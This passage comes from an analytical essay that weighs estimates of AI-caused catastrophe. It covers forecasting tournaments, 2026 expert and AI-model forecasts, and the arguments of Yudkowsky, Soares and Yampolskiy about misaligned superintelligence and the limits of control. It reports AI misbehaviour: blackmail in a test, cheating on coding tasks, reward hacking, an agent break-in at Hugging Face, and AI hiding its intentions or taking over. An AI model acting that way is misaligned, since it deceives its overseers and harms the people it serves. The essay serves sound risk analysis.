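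CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates such bounds with a die. Someone has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, because any of the three unseen sides could also have a star. With AI, nobody knows how many possibilities there are in total.

Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle that their model gives an upper bound on the risk, and they would happily add Dung's scenario as a fifth survival story. But they doubt they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their list to one of the obvious reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend doesn't come, the reason will seldom be missing from the list. This comparison seems weak, because people have seen friends miss many parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside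 powerful AI for thousands of years. The fifth story could also push the risk below their 5% figure. If it had an even chance of working, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall to 3.1%. The estimate stays at 5% or more only if that chance is 20% or less.

The paper's estimate is an upper bound only if its model covers every danger, and the paper acknowledges that the model doesn't. For example, before anyone builds powerful AI, the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over the race to build it, and a technical plateau wouldn't protect against that.

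The five-stage estimate by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, which drew the multiple-stage objection, shows how much an omitted danger can matter. In *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, the blogger gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training aligns them, 70% that better methods succeed if it doesn't, 60% that a near-disaster leads people to shut the systems down, and 20% that AI can't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five protections fail is 2.6%. This figure covers only misaligned AI. The blogger separately gives about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, so most of the total risk comes from dangers outside the calculation. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* lists further dangers that the five stages handle poorly, including a gradual loss of power to AI competitors and a single rogue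 system among many aligned ones.

Accounting for what a model omits can therefore raise or lower an estimate. The table shows the effect of adding either a protection that works half the time or a separate danger that has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe regardless of the listed protections.

| Original estimate | With the extra protection | With the extra danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.0% |
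| 6.25% | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| 65.6% | 32.8% | 66.0% |

The extra danger multiplies the strong optimist's estimate by about 100 but hardly changes the pessimist's. The extra protection lowers the pessimist's estimate by almost 33 percentage points and the optimist's by a negligible amount. Someone with a very low estimate should therefore worry most about having overlooked dangers, and someone with a very high estimate about having overlooked protections.

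### When several things must all go right

In the survival-story model, humanity needs only one protection to work. If survival instead requires several things to all go right, multiplying their probabilities in the same way produces a very high estimate of catastrophe. For example, six requirements with a 50% chance each give a 1.6% chance of survival and a 98.4% chance of catastrophe.

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, posting as So8res, 2022) explains its estimate of a more than 90% chance of AI catastrophe within our lifetimes by listing what survival would require. Some requirements concern the state of the world, such as a leading developer having enough time to make its system safe. Others concern research, such as noticing every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The rest concern the developer, whose managers must be able to tell real solutions from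 fake ones and whose staff must not leak the technology.

This reasoning is open to the multiple-stage objection in reverse. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, which is itself pessimistic, shows how easily multiplying survival chances can produce a high estimate of catastrophe. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, merely because 99% feels reasonable, ends up with a 63% chance of catastrophe.

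*generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and a doubter, raises the same problem. The pessimist argues that two dozen things will change when AI becomes stronger than people, and that developers can't get them all right on the first attempt. If the 24 requirements were independent, even a 95% chance of meeting each would give only a 29% chance of meeting them all. The doubter replies that the same reasoning could have "proved" image generators impossible, since they have to get hands, birds, colours and much else right. But these tasks weren't independent, and the generators exist.

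Soares accepts that the requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, and that this makes survival more likely than the product of their probabilities. He writes that adding requirements can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. Suppose each of six requirements has a 50% chance of being met, which gives a 1.6% chance of survival. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will prove competent, and each requirement would then have a 90% chance of being met, the chance of survival rises to 6.7%. Most of that 6.7% comes from the possibility that he has underestimated humanity's competence.

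A commenter called titotal pointed out that the list omits the premise that an early rogue AI would be certain to defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who edited the post, replied that human intelligence is far below what is possible, and cited a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human play at Go after about three days of practice. Go has fixed rules and needs no factories or armies, so the program's success is limited evidence about a real conflict. If humanity had a 50% chance of stopping such an AI, the 98.4% estimate would fall to 49.2%.

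## Forecasting tournaments and their low estimates

Carlsmith, Soares, and Cappelen and colleagues each based their estimates on an explicit argument. Forecasting tournaments instead collect probabilities from many people, often recruited for the accuracy of their past forecasts. In the largest tournament on threats to humanity, the median probability given for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. With a 10% chance of a flaw and a 10% fallback estimate, the correction would raise this to about 1.3%. But good forecasters should allow for being wrong before giving a number, and if these forecasters did, 0.38% needs no correction.

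### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to a summary by Hadshar and the institute, 169 people took part. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Over four stages, they made forecasts, worked in teams to improve them and explained their reasoning in writing. The institute gave prizes for good explanations because it wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade one another.

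The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for deadlines after 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring". Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the closest predictions scored best. This encourages careful thought if careful people tend to reach similar answers. But it can't expose a mistake that nearly everyone shares, because anyone who expects others to make that mistake will score well.

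The people who scored best also gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Hadshar is cautious about this result because superforecasters outscored the experts only by better predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

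The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe. The median AI expert gave 3% and 12%, though only about 30 AI experts answered, compared with 88 superforecasters.

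Neither event is the same as an AI catastrophe in the broader sense. Billions of people could live permanently under AI control without either event occurring, and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would count as one of them even if the survivors recovered. The threshold of 5,000 people also matters, because participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult and that AI would gain little from hunting down people in remote places. Someone who accepts this argument could give extinction a tiny probability and still expect AI to take over.

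Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in discussions over four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

Some answers were also far above the median. For extinction by 2030, the median superforecaster gave one in a million, but the highest answer was 10%, according to a discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Among 88 people, that answer alone raises the mean to at least 0.11%, more than a thousand times the median. A reader who thought every superforecaster equally likely to be right would have to use the mean, though the lone 10% might also be a mistake.

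Skilled forecasters do not always give low estimates. In *This 25% forecast is an order of magnitude different*, a forum commenter asks why one group of strong forecasters gave an estimate about ten times as high as the one on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone.

### The institute's forecasts in 2026

The institute now runs a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys in waves. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts. The table compares their estimates with those from 2022. Each estimate is for an AI-caused disaster that kills about a tenth of humanity or more.

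| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The last row gives the median forecast of four leading models, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported at the launch. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) gives the same chance by 2030, under 0.5%, but a slightly lower figure for 2050, below 5%. The institute reruns the forecasts weekly, so the 2050 estimate may have fallen after the launch.

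The models' estimates are very close to those of the 2022 AI experts. That may be a coincidence, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports that each model does its own web research, so it can find published forecasts. The match therefore adds little support to either set of numbers. The 2026 panel's estimates for 2050 and 2100 are lower than the 2022 experts', even though AI had improved faster than most people expected. Different people answered, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

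AI forecasters are now about as good as professionals on questions that resolve within months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest in which a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that the institute also found in July that AI forecasters had probably reached parity on its own test. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks these systems still sometimes make errors in probability and are too confident in their reasoning.

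These contests mostly ask about events such as elections and wars. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, points out that there is much less evidence about how well superforecasters, human or AI, handle long-term and very strange events. Its author asked two AI forecasting systems for the probability that the United States and China would sign a certain kind of treaty to slow down AI, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. The author, whose own movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at, but admitted that this was "a bad look".

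### Counting the same doubt twice

A superforecaster might have an argument that puts the chance of extinction at 0.01%, but think there is a 3% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case they would estimate 10%. Their forecast would then be 0.31%. A reader who doesn't realize that this forecast already accounts for possible flaws in the argument might apply the same correction again and get 0.60%, almost doubling the estimate without learning anything new.

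If q is the flaw chance, correcting twice with the same q and the same fallback has the same effect as correcting once with a flaw chance of:

1 − (1−q)² = 2q − q²

A 10% flaw chance therefore becomes 19%.

If there is evidence that a forecaster allowed too little for error, a further correction is justified, but it should add only the missing allowance. If the record suggests that the superforecaster's flaw chance should have been 10% rather than 3%, the reader should correct the original 0.01% once, using 10%, which gives 1.0%. Applying the 10% to the published 0.31% gives 1.3%, which is too high. Forecasters seldom publish the original estimate and the flaw chance separately, so the reader has to guess how much they allowed for error.

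The superforecasters' estimates limit how large a flaw chance they could have allowed for, because an all-things-considered estimate can't be lower than the flaw chance multiplied by the fallback. If the fallback for extinction by 2100 is the AI experts' 3%, the superforecasters' 0.38% allows a flaw chance of up to about 13%, which seems reasonable. Their estimate of one in a million for 2030 is harder to defend. The experts' median for that date was 0.02%, which as the fallback would allow a flaw chance of at most 0.5%.

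A reader in 2026 also knows what has happened since 2022. Revising a forecast because of later events is ordinary updating, and it would be necessary even if the forecasters had allowed for the right amount of error.

### How the forecasters did on AI progress

Some of the tournament's questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

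| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters had underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI experts less so. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the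 median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one such problem in September 2026.

But the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, by a factor of at least 30. So the forecasters don't seem to have underestimated change in general.

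Forecasters who gave dramatic events some chance also did no better, on average, than a rule of always predicting no change. The rule does well on unlikely events that don't happen, and many of the resolved questions were about such events, including some on nuclear and biological weapons. Its good score doesn't make it a good guide to rare disasters, because it would score equally well until one happened.

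Some well-known predictions about AI expected progress sooner than it came. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five predictions as settled. Four had failed: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad, came true. The site picks the loudest predictions, so its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general. Still, Hinton, Amodei and Musk made the first three failed predictions, and all three have also given fairly high estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. Todd found that company leaders' predictions were only slightly too fast over the past 18 months, and estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of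 the pace in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress.

People who worry about AI catastrophe don't always overestimate AI progress. The Epoch AI post *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who forecast a year ahead, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. The group's median forecast for the best score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their forecast was too high on a software test (88%, against an actual 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against 82%). They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. But they overestimated public alarm, expecting 2% of Americans to call computers and technology the country's most important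 problem when about 0.6% did.

### What slow forecasts imply about extinction

Underestimating the speed of AI progress doesn't necessarily mean underestimating the risk of extinction. A person can expect superhuman AI next year and still think that people will keep it under control, or that it couldn't kill everyone if it tried. The tournament's participants disagreed about all of these things, and an AI winning a mathematics medal tests only their forecasts of the speed of progress.

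A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much their estimates depended on the speed of AI progress. The superforecasters who answered it had given a median of 0.225% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. When the institute asked them to assume that somebody develops AGI by 2070, they gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The second question didn't specify AI as the cause, so the effect of the assumption may be smaller than these figures suggest.

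Experts on the 2026 panel thought speed mattered about as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, their median chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is so rapid that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These answers suggest that correcting a completely wrong assumption about speed would multiply an estimate by about three to five. This would leave the superforecasters near 1%, well below Hinton's or Hubinger's estimates.

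But that may understate the importance of speed. AGI "by 2070" could arrive as late as 2069, leaving only three decades for a disaster before 2100, and the superforecasters tripled their answer to 3% when the deadline was 2200. For a smaller study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. But the sceptics gave a 30% chance of AI doing severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%. Severe harm is a broader event, but the sceptics seem to have expected much of the danger to come after 2100. If powerful AI arrives sooner than they expected, some of that 30% might fall in this century.

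Participants' forecasting records do not settle whose estimates of long-term risk are better. Across the 38 resolved questions, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of that risk. The AI experts, who gave higher estimates of extinction risk, did better than the superforecasters on the four AI outcomes, but four outcomes are too few to show that higher estimates are more accurate.

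### From a miss rate to a flaw chance

With enough assumptions, the record on AI progress can still produce a flaw chance. Count a forecast as a miss if the group gave less than a 10% chance to what happened. The superforecasters missed on three of the four AI outcomes, a rate of 75%. Forecasters with a sound view of AI progress should be this surprised about 10% of the time. If q is the chance that their view was flawed, and a flawed view always produces a miss, then:

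(1−q) × 10% + q × 100% = 75%

This makes q about 72%. We can use the superforecasters' own estimate of 1% for extinction if AGI arrives by 2070 as the fallback. Their 0.225% then becomes 0.28 × 0.225% + 0.72 × 1%, or about 0.8%. With the AI experts' 6% as the fallback, it becomes 4.4%.

The same method adjusts the experts' estimate much less. They missed only on the Olympiad, so q is about 17%, and their estimate rises from 2% to 2.7%.

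This is a very weak inference. Four outcomes are too few to measure a miss rate, and if the superforecasters had missed on two of them instead of three, q would fall to 44%. The outcomes also weren't independent. The same improvements in language models probably raised all the scores, so the three misses may be closer to one mistake counted three times. The inference also depends on which questions are chosen. Someone who looked only at hydrogen and carbon removal would conclude that these forecasters expect new technology too soon.

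The calculation also counts some doubt twice, since the 0.225% must already include some chance of AGI by 2070. And q here covers only the chance that the superforecasters had a flawed view of the speed of AI progress, not the chance that they were wrong about whether people can control AI or survive a conflict with it. If they were wrong about that, 1% is too low a fallback, but we can't work out the right one from their forecasts of test scores.

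Forecasts of smaller disasters would be a more relevant test. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. AIRO also covers smaller losses, and Harford suggests that we might learn something about the larger risks from these, much as astronomers use small asteroid impacts to check their models. If such events prove far more common than the panel expects, that would be evidence that its members underestimate danger as well as speed. It wouldn't settle how often a small disaster grows into one that kills a tenth of humanity. The panel's members disagree about that, and some expect early disasters to lead to safeguards before anything so large can happen.

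## Two near-certain estimates: Yudkowsky and Soares, and Yampolskiy

The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave humanity a 99.6% chance of reaching 2100 without extinction from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI, are about as confident that AI will cause extinction if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put the risk as high as 99.99%. Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how developers train AI, while Yampolskiy relies mostly on the limits of what anyone can prove or predict about a machine smarter than people. The two estimates could therefore be wrong for different reasons.

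### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book begins by explaining how AI models are trained. A new model consists of billions of random numbers, called weights, and training repeatedly adjusts each one to give better answers. Nobody designs the resulting mechanisms. Biologists would struggle to predict an animal's behaviour from its DNA, and engineers understand even less about how a model's weights produce its behaviour.

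Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training doesn't determine which goals a model ends up with. Evolution favoured people who liked sweet food, because sweet food supplied energy. Once people had more control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies no energy. Similarly, a model that earned approval during training might, with more power, drug people so that they always express approval. The book's online resources give a more everyday example, which *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes. An AI that learned to paint a barn red may have ended up pursuing smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these goals would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour in a more capable system.

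Such a system needn't hate anyone to be dangerous. People clear orangutans' forests even though most wish the animals no harm. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to one of the book's reviewers, adds the instrumental convergence argument that Thorstad rejects: people use resources that the AI could use, and they might switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares think that only an extremely small share of the goals training could produce would be good for people in all circumstances, and that humanity would lose a conflict with an AI that had any other goal. They think even an AI only as smart as a moderate genius would win, because it could copy itself immediately, think faster than people and work without rest.

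Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why developers couldn't correct the problem as they went along. They divide the future into "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first attempt in the second. A passage from the online resources, reproduced in the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. Making Bob the mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because the townspeople could still throw him out. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right the first time, as with some space probes, but say those engineers had well-tested theories, which AI research lacks.

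### How sure they are, and of what

In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares calls the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like today's technology. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement that Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, calls extinction "the expected outcome". Someone who put the probability at 60% could use either phrase.

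Soares told *The Times* that the chance of extinction is "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). Yudkowsky told a *New York Times* reporter that there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him, according to *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of the profile.

In their online answer to the question *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their book's title expresses "complete certitude". They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

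*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, by a MIRI researcher, says the book argues that everyone would die, but not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. The researcher thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake, because no single book on such a contested subject should make anyone that confident. The authors' own confidence comes partly from many years of looking for solutions and finding none.

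A failed search for a solution is evidence that none exists, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose a workable solution had an even chance of existing. If the searchers had an 80% chance of finding a solution that existed, their failure lowers the chance that there is one from 50% to 17%. If they had only a 30% chance, it falls to 41%. To lower it to 5%, they would have needed about a 95% chance. That seems high for a small group that did much of its work before language models existed.

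The claim applies only if developers use present methods, and that condition is also less definite than it looks. The MIRI researcher thinks the field may go through several paradigm shifts before anyone builds superintelligence. If a system built after those shifts still counts as using present methods, the claim covers techniques that nobody has seen, and the authors have less reason to be sure about them. If it doesn't count, the claim may never apply to anything.

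### Predicting the end without the path

Soares and Yudkowsky's more general reason for their confidence is that some outcomes are easier to predict than the events leading to them. They call the outcomes "easy calls" and the events "hard calls". Nobody can predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will make against a human player, but everyone knows it will win. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* reports another of their examples, an ice cube in hot water, which will melt although nobody could trace the path of each molecule.

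The second part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that destroys humanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer it as a forecast. In *Resources for Part II* they point out that each turn in such a story may be plausible while the whole story is very unlikely. For example, ten turns with a 70% chance each have a 2.8% chance of all happening. But if 95% of possible stories end in extinction, extinction is 95% likely, however improbable each story is.

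This is correct, and it answers critics who reject the conclusion because the story of Sable is far-fetched, but it doesn't show that 95% of the stories end that way. People are certain of the outcomes in the comparisons because they have watched a great deal of ice melt and have an enormous record of Stockfish's games. Stockfish's victory also depends on the starting position, since a grandmaster who began with an extra queen would very probably beat it. An AI that wanted to defeat humanity would start at a disadvantage too, because people supply its electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence would make up for this, and they may be right, but nobody has a record of such contests.

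The many paths to extinction also share assumptions. A thousand different takeover scenarios, by cyberattack, engineered disease, persuasion and so on, would all depend on the assumption that training gave the AI goals that conflict with human survival. If that assumption is wrong, all of them fail. Having many paths therefore raises m, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, but does not lower q, the chance that the argument is flawed.

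Critics can make their own easy call that AI will become safe, by a path that can't be known in advance. People have made cars, planes and electricity much safer by using them, noticing faults and fixing them, without having to foresee which faults would turn up. At least one of the two easy calls must be wrong. In an earlier essay, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky wrote that some propositions about the future did seem forced, "but those should be relatively rare". Deciding whether extinction is one of them requires going back to the steps of the argument.

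### Human faults or alien ones

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute nearly all of those steps. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and begin by noting that their critics expect this to destroy the world.

They think evolution is the wrong comparison for training. Evolution could shape behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in the network directly, which makes it more like learning in a brain. The results of learning are fairly predictable. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

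Barnett and colleagues also dispute the book's evidence. Its online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and a spell of antisemitism from the chatbot Grok, and presents them as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the list supports a theory of human drives. They add that the models rarely behave this way.

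The book anticipates part of this, arguing that developers repeatedly train chatbots to sound friendly, so a friendly answer reveals little about what a model would do with more power. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because people know from long experience that coworkers rarely poison cookies, but they have no experience with AI systems able to take over.

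*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* accepts that evolution and training work differently and that the book doesn't fully explore the differences. It makes its own argument that training a model on human approval would teach it the approvers' errors. For example, slaveholders who trained an AI this way would get one that defended slavery. It also claims that no current model is aligned, and that models look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much damage.

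Barnett and colleagues probably have the stronger argument about evolution, so the first step is fairly likely to be flawed. But the fallback probability would stay well above zero. Bob, the co-worker in the authors' example, has entirely human drives, and few people would want to make him a dictator. If training produces something like a human character, a superintelligence could still be dangerous, though an estimate of 95% would be hard to justify.

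### What to make of an untested theory

The essay's title refers to Barnett and colleagues' broader complaint that a theory about how training works is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it only describes future superintelligence. They think such a theory should make predictions about existing models. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave, and then said their theory had always been compatible with both.

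Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nature is sometimes unfair. Engineers can't test a space probe in the place where it has to work, but the danger to the probe is still real. This is a reasonable defence of taking an untestable risk seriously, but a poor defence of their confidence. People usually discover that a theory is wrong by testing it, so someone who can't run the tests should put the chance of a flaw higher. However, the complaint that the theory can't be tested doesn't help us estimate f, and it applies equally to the prediction that later systems will remain as manageable as GPT-5.

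Events since the essay haven't settled which theory is right. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a case of systems pursuing a task in ways their developers never intended. But Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking, in which a system games the measure of its own success, as one of the most plausible risks. Both theories allow for such an incident, so it gives little evidence for one over the other.

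### One attempt or many

The critics seem to care most about whether developers get only one attempt. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between AI systems that people can switch off and systems that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off, yet it couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to have similar, partial power for a long time, during which people will see problems and correct them. Developers made language models far more controllable in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without any breakthrough in alignment.

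The book's resources compare a slow increase in AI's power to raising captive dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, once mature they "will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slow upbringing would make them safer. Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger reply is that even gradual progress will at some point produce the first system that could take over, and no earlier system can show how it will behave once it notices that it can.

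In the comments on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher argued that in reality there would be many Bobs, rising from intern to manager to mayor over successive generations. The disaster could come without warning only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expected increasingly large failures along the way. Humanity might well ignore these failures, but then it would have "had many shots and missed them all".

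Another commenter answered that people can fix every failure they observe and still rely on a monitoring method they have never tested against a system able to win. A third countered that a machine that works in America usually works in Australia, so we can't tell how likely the methods are to fail just from knowing that the conditions are new.

This last point seems right, and it means the step depends on how likely methods that worked on every weaker system are to work on the first one that could take over. If that chance is 90%, the need to succeed at the first attempt creates a 10% risk. An estimate of 95% requires a chance of 5% or less. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for thinking the chance is low, chiefly that nobody understands the systems well. Such reasons could justify 50% or 20%, but it is hard to see how they could single out 5%.

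### Other readings of the book

A review on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, calls Yudkowsky and Soares's central thesis unproven because it rests on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If each question had a 90% chance of being answered their way, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of catastrophe would be 73%. A 95% chance of catastrophe requires about 98.3% on each question, and a 99.5% chance requires more than 99.8%. Soares would suspect another multiple-stage fallacy, and the answers may well have a common cause. Even so, he and Yudkowsky need to be nearly certain of all three answers.

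The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%, also called Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident. A MIRI researcher replied that the blogger was arguably more confident than they were. Measured by odds, this is true for Soares's estimate of 95%, since 2.6% means odds of 37 to 1 against catastrophe and 95% means only 19 to 1 in favour. But adding the blogger's separate 8% for other AI dangers lowers the odds against catastrophe to about 9 to 1, which makes Soares the more confident of the two.

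Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, put off reading the book because it might leave him with unwelcome moral duties. Once he started, he finished it within a day. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that it was better than the reviews had led him to expect. He sorts the debate into layers. The first contains the objections that occur to people straight away, the second the standard answers, the third the replies to those answers, and so on. As recently as January 2025, his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now places his earlier arguments in the first layer.

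Gowers was still uncertain after reading further. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be, and he describes himself as "far too uncertain" to urge a particular view on anyone. His reaction is some evidence about q. A mathematician of his ability can usually find out whether a proof works by checking it, but he studied this argument carefully and still couldn't say how much of it to believe. This suggests that a reader cannot get the chance of a flaw below 1% just by reading closely.

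### Yampolskiy and the limits of control

Scribner reports Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate without a deadline or a condition. Yampolskiy's case for it comes from his academic work, including a book published in 2024, where he argues that nobody will ever be able to fully explain, predict or control a superintelligent system. He has compared the search for permanent safety to the search for a perpetual motion machine.

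Part of the case uses Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no program can check every possible program for whether it would ever hurt people. If someone adds an instruction to a harmless program to hurt somebody as soon as it stops, the combined program will hurt somebody only if the original stops. A perfect checker for harm could therefore be used to determine whether the original stops, which Turing proved no program can do in every case.

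Yampolskiy's other arguments are less formal. He argues that no one can foresee every action of a more intelligent system, because doing so would require being as intelligent as the system. He also argues that no machine can obey every order, because a machine told to "Disobey!" breaks that order whatever it does.

None of these limits is in doubt, but each is narrower than it sounds. Turing's theorem rules out a checker that works on every program. People can still prove that a particular program is safe in some respect, as engineers have done for small pieces of critical software, and developers could run only programs they can verify. That would exclude today's large models, because nobody knows how to prove much about them. This is a serious problem, but it comes from what people don't yet know and might not last. Outcomes can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them, and that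 applies to safe outcomes too. Nobody can foresee Stockfish's moves, but everyone can foresee that it will follow the rules of chess and stop when somebody turns off the computer. The order to disobey shows only that perfect obedience is impossible, and people could accept a machine that fails to obey paradoxical orders.

The argument needs three more premises to get from imperfect control to near-certain catastrophe. Imperfect control must leave some risk every year, that yearly risk must not shrink too quickly, and a failure must be final, unlike a plane crash, which airlines can survive and learn from. If all three hold, the cumulative risk approaches 100% over unlimited time.

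### How a small risk accumulates

If the risk is the same every year, r, the chance of catastrophe within n years is:

1 − (1−r)ⁿ

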